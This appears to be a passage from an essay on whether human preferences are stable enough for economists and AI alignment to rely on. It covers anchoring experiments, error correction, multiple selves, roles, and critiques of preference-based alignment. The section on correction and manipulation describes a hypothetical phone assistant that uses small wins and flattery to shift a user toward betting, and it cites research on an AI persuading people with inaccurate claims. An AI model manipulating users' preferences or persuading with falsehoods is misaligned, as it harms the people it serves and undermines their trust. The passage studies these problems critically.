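So far we have assumed that Ana has values for the economist to find. One of the best-known pieces of evidence against that assumption is the social security number experiment, which Armstrong and Mindermann used to show how complicated human biases are. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six products without mentioning their prices, which averaged about $70 in the shops. The students first said whether they would buy each product for a sum in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number. They then stated the most they would pay. Either answer could decide whether a student really bought a product, and the procedure gave students a reason to state their true limit.

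| Product | Average limit, lowest fifth of numbers | Average limit, highest fifth of numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |
| Design book | $12.82 | $30.00 |
| Belgian chocolates | $9.55 | $20.64 |

Each fifth had only about eleven students, so these gaps are rough, but much smaller ones would raise the same problem. A number that has nothing to do with wine changed what the students would pay for it. Yet more than 95% of them valued the keyboard above the trackball and the better wine above the ordinary one. They seem to have known which product in each pair they liked more, but not how much either was worth to them in money.

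Perhaps they were just unsure what they would be getting. To rule this out, Ariely and colleagues had 132 people, mostly students, listen to an unpleasant noise before putting a price on hearing it again. They first asked some whether they would listen again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. The first group then demanded an average of 40 cents to hear more of the noise, and the second group 60 cents. Both groups wanted more money for longer noises, and the gap between the groups didn't close over nine rounds.

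In a version with 90 students and stakes ten times as high, social security numbers again affected the price, but not how annoying the students found the noise compared with missing a bus or discovering that the milk had gone off. That suggests the students had a stable dislike of the noise but made up how much money it was worth to avoid it.

Ariely and colleagues think that people often start with a range of acceptable prices, make a first choice within it for whatever reason, and then keep their later choices consistent with the first. In another experiment, 44 students heard three different noises and considered a different payment for listening to each. Half considered 10 cents, then 50, then 90, and the other half considered the same sums in the opposite order. By the third noise, everyone had seen all three sums, but those who started with 90 cents asked for 63 cents on average, compared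 with 45 for those who started with 10.

An economist who saw only one student's later prices would find them orderly and could fit a utility function to them. The function would predict her next price quite well, but the overall level of her prices would depend partly on her social security number. Consistency is therefore weak evidence that a person had the preference before anyone asked. *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, a follow-up to these experiments, raises the possibility that people don't always know whether a familiar activity is pleasant or unpleasant.

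If first choices carry this much weight, some exhortations may work because they come before a person's first choice. Suppose a friend urges Ana to save half of her first pay packet. She has no settled view on how much to save, so she follows his advice, and in later months she treats half as the normal amount. His advice would then have a lasting effect without correcting an error, because she had no earlier preference that she was failing to act on. The experiments on prices don't test this, but a bank could test it by suggesting different amounts to new customers at random.

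### Would she accept the correction?

A natural proposal is to let the person decide. On this view, Ana's spending was an error if she would agree that it was one after someone pointed it out. Thaler and Sunstein often appeal to what people would recognise as better on reflection, and economists who let subjects revise inconsistent choices rely on a similar idea.

The proposal works well when the person already accepts a standard and has failed to apply it. The customer with the expensive energy supplier will say "oh, I didn't see that", and so will the pedestrian after jumping back onto the kerb. Many people who rank options in a circle also change their choices once they notice the circle. In these cases, the person can say what went wrong and would probably give the same answer to anyone who asked.

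Savage's correction of his answers to Allais's problem is less clear. He still felt drawn to both of his original choices, and reversed one only because he let his answer to a simpler question decide. Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with this, but they don't think it revealed a preference he already had. Someone who started from a different comparison might have kept the choice Savage reversed and changed the other.

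People also accept corrections because of who is correcting them, or because they are tired of arguing. How much Ana's agreement tells us depends on how readily she would have agreed if she had made no mistake. Suppose we think it equally likely that her spending was or wasn't an error. If she would accept her friend's criticism with probability 0.8 in the first case and 0.4 in the second, then her agreement raises the probability of error to

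0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4) = 0.67

A more forceful friend might get her to agree with probability 0.95 if she was wrong and 0.9 if she wasn't. She would agree more often, but her agreement would raise the probability that she was wrong to only 0.51.

This calculation treats acceptance as evidence of whether a choice was an error. If acceptance is instead what *makes* the choice an error, the forceful friend is right nearly every time he tells someone they chose wrongly. He could even make a choice an error one day and the opposite choice an error the next.

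We could add conditions to prevent this. Ana might have to hear the case for spending as well, from someone with nothing to gain, and still accept the correction a week later. Each condition removes some kinds of pressure, so a correction that survives them all deserves more trust. But choosing the conditions means judging which influences on Ana are legitimate. We can't base that judgement on her utility function, because we need the conditions to find out what her utility function is.

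### Correction and manipulation

This problem matters in practice when an AI system can change the preferences it is meant to satisfy. Micah Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show that designers who assume preferences are fixed may reward a system for influencing people in ways those people don't want. They compare eight definitions of what the system should aim for when preferences can change, and find that each either tends to allow unwanted influence or is too cautious.

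A definition in terms of utility runs into trouble when a person's utilities can be changed. Suppose saving is worth 2 to Ana and a night of online betting is worth 1. An assistant on her phone sends her small wins and flattering messages until betting is worth 3 to her. She now bets instead of saving, which is worse by her old values but better by her new ones, and she says she is glad.

Now suppose the activity is singing in a choir instead of betting. At first, Ana would rather save the subscription money, so saving is again worth 2 to her and the choir 1. A friend drags her along for a few weeks, and the choir becomes worth 3 to her. She says she is glad.

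The utilities are the same in both stories, so any rule based only on them must treat the two alike. The assistant may make either change if its goal is to satisfy the preferences Ana ends up with, but neither if it should serve the preferences she started with or make only changes that are better by both. Most of us would want to distinguish the stories, because the betting firm profits from her losses and would rather she didn't know how its messages work, while her friend was open about what he was doing and she can leave the choir whenever she likes. We could include these facts about how her preferences changed in a richer model, but we would first have to decide that they matter.

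Steven Byrnes, in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, goes through attempts to define the difference between counsel and manipulation precisely enough to build into an AI. He doesn't think any of them solves his problem:

- *Compare what the person wants with what she would have wanted if the AI had done nothing.* Max Harms suggested penalising all such changes as a stopgap. Byrnes objects that plain facts can change what someone wants, so the AI would also avoid informing people, though he conceded after a reply from Harms that he might have overstated this.
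- *Ask whether the AI is moving her towards what she would conclude after unlimited reflection in good conditions.* Byrnes thinks this is worth considering but has no idea how to train an AI of the kind he studies to want it.
- *Require the AI not to care what she ends up wanting.* A good teacher does care whether the pupil understands, and a change in what someone understands often changes what she wants.
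- *Let the AI learn which kinds of influence people approve of.* If people's approval can itself shift over time, an AI with other goals might gradually shift it.

Byrnes suspects there is no useful definition of manipulation. In his view, people feel manipulated when they trace an action to somebody else's free will instead of their own, and they picture free will as having no earlier cause. But everyone's desires have causes, so the better an AI can predict someone, the less sense it makes to ask whether her decision was really hers. He adds that people tend to say "counsel" for influence they like and "manipulation" for influence they don't.

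This seems too pessimistic about the ordinary distinction. Ana's sister may know exactly how Ana will react to the news that the boiler has failed, and tell her for that reason, without manipulating her. We can ask whether the words would have worked as well if they had been false, and whether they would still work if Ana knew why the speaker chose them. Neither test requires an uncaused will. The AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments on political opinions would do badly on the first test, since its inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as its accurate ones.

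But the tests can give the wrong result. A coach who shouts "you can do it!" may help a runner whether or not it is true, and few people would call that manipulation. So even if the distinction makes sense, drawing it takes moral judgement about particular cases, and Byrnes is right that nobody has turned that judgement into something a designer can implement.

### Several selves

If it is hard to say which part of a person is the error, perhaps we should stop looking for one. Some economists describe a person as several selves with different preferences. In this description, Ana values saving at 2 and spending at 1 when she plans, and at 0.8 and 1 at the end of the month, and neither self is making a mistake.

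This description explains why people tell themselves what they should do, which would be puzzling if each person were a single agent. When Ana sticks a note saying "you should save" on the fridge, the planner is trying to influence the Ana who opens the fridge on the last day of the month. It also explains why she might ask a friend to nag her and then resent it when he does, since he is taking the planner's side rather than telling her what she wants.

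Economists sometimes call one outcome better for a person only if all of her selves prefer it. Ana's selves disagree, so we can no longer say which outcome is better for her by this standard. Bernheim and Rangel show that the standard matches their own when any irrelevant circumstance can accompany any set of options and the person maximises some utility function in each circumstance. The experiments on anchored prices roughly met these conditions, so we can apply the standard there without believing that anyone has several selves.

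For decisions over time, they get a more surprising result. If we count only plans a person commits to all at once, the best plan for her is the one her earliest self would pick, even if that self is no wiser than the later ones. Later selves can't choose the past, so we have no evidence of what they would have wanted done about it and can't show that they would object to the plan.

The theorist also chooses how many selves to model. Infante and colleagues think two selves may reasonably describe a drug user who keeps trying to quit. They are more doubtful about a model in which students are cautious in laboratory gambles because they have deliberately limited their own access to cash.

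### Values that depend on the situation

Joe's shifting weights suggest another description, in which a person has several concerns and the situation determines how much each one counts. On this description, a friend who says "you should think of your health" raises w, the weight Joe gives to health, from 0.4 to 0.6, and Joe takes the fruit. The friend needn't tell Joe anything new, threaten him or correct a mistake.

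This would explain why the effect of the texts to households near Kyoto wore off and then returned when the texts resumed after a break. The texts may have briefly made people give more weight to a concern they already had. It also explains why two people can urge Joe in opposite directions and both succeed, each by mentioning something he cares about.

However, we can no longer say, at least on the basis of Joe's values, that the first friend helped him and the second led him astray. The description also predicts very little unless we can say in advance which situations produce which weights, because if we choose the weights after seeing what he took, we can explain any choice.

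Some economists have tried to combine this description with a single utility function. Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer assume that a consumer gives too much weight to whatever stands out, and that a rational consumer would give each feature of a product a constant weight. From enough of her choices, the economist can work out the constant weights and call them what she truly wants. Infante and colleagues count this as an attempt to recover hidden preferences. The calculation works only because the model assumes that the constant weights exist.

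### Roles and norms

People also do things because of their roles and relationships. Ben, the anthropologist in Elqayam and colleagues' experiment, has a professional code that requires him to respect the sect's beliefs. A colleague who says "you should respect their beliefs" is telling him what an anthropologist does. She needn't be claiming that he wants to respect them, or that doing so would turn out best.

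Describing people in terms of their roles explains why it matters who is speaking. A club's chair can tell the treasurer that he should keep the receipts, but a stranger who said the same would sound presumptuous, even though the receipts are equally useful either way. Roles also explain replies that have nothing to do with utility, such as "that's not my job". And they explain how someone can do what she should while wishing she didn't have to, without our having to find a hidden desire that outweighed the others.

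Knowing what a person's roles require is much less help when the roles conflict. If Ana's mother needs money for a new boiler and Ana has promised her husband to save for a deposit, she can't work out how much to send from a list of what daughters and wives should do. A utility function gives us a rate of exchange between the two goals, and lets us predict that she will send more if the winter is cold. A role can also be bad. A gang member who kills an informer may be doing exactly what the gang expects of him, so criticising him requires a standard from outside the role.

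### The case against preferences in AI

Most researchers who train AI systems on human judgements have worked only with preferences. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. They found that 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, 87% relied on maximising utility in some form, and only 9% identified whose values they meant.

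Smart and colleagues were bound to find a lot of utility maximisation, because they started from four well-known papers, most of them about training AI on human feedback, and looked at work that cites them. The readers agreed about 84% of the time on whether a paper used utility maximisation, but only 51% of the time on whether it treated values as fixed, so the finding that 53% of papers did so means little.

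Smart and colleagues build on *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), in which Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise what they call the "preferentist" approach. Smart and colleagues summarise this approach as assuming that preferences represent human values adequately, that being rational means satisfying one's preferences as far as possible, and that AI systems will be safe if they are matched to data about preferences. Joe is a counterexample to the first assumption if his preference at the counter leaves out things he cares about. People who understand the argument against their Allais choices and keep them anyway cast doubt on the second. The betting assistant is a problem for the third, because it satisfies all the preferences it has created. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather have AI systems follow norms that suit their role, such as assistant, and that the people affected agree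 on.

A utility function can give weight to friendship, justice and a neighbour's happiness, and a researcher can estimate it again next year. Smart and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that anyone who uses this framework is committed to seeing values as individual, unchanging and all of one kind. The framework does require a definite ranking of every pair of options in every situation. If people don't have one, a reward model will produce a ranking anyway, and its scores won't show which comparisons the raters could have made and which the model filled in.

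### The model as an approximation

Defenders of the model can use it without claiming that it describes what goes on inside people. Infante and colleagues themselves suggest a modest version of this, which they call regularisation. A geographer who maps unemployment has to assign each job seeker one home, though some have two and some have none. She makes a few arbitrary decisions so that the data fit the map, and doesn't claim to have discovered where anyone really lives. Similarly, a doctor who has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient might have only the patient's inconsistent answers to an old survey. The doctor could fit a utility function to those answers and use it to choose, without supposing that the patient had it in mind.

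Bernheim and Rangel give a reason to expect this to work when people are nearly consistent. They prove that their criterion for whether a person is better off converges to that of ordinary utility theory as the anomalies in the person's choices shrink. Suppose that irrelevant numbers can move the most Ana would pay for a bottle of wine anywhere between $9 and $28. By their criterion, she is better off buying it at $5 but not at $40, and at most prices in between the criterion gives no answer. If irrelevant numbers can move her limit only between $14 and $16, the criterion gives an answer at nearly every price, and an economist who ignores the anomaly and assumes a limit of $15 will seldom be wrong.

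How good the approximation is therefore depends on what we use it for. The students with the social security numbers agreed so well about which wine was better that a shop could rely on their ranking. But a city deciding whether to spend $5 a head on free mugs would reject the plan if it valued a mug at $3.12 and approve it at $7.12.

If Ana says in every mood that she would like to save more, her bank can treat her spending as a mistake and remind her to save, without deciding what her true self is. If she says so only in the week after payday, a reminder at the end of the month supports one of her opinions against another. The same utility function might fit her choices in both cases, so the bank would have to ask her more than once whether she wants to save more.
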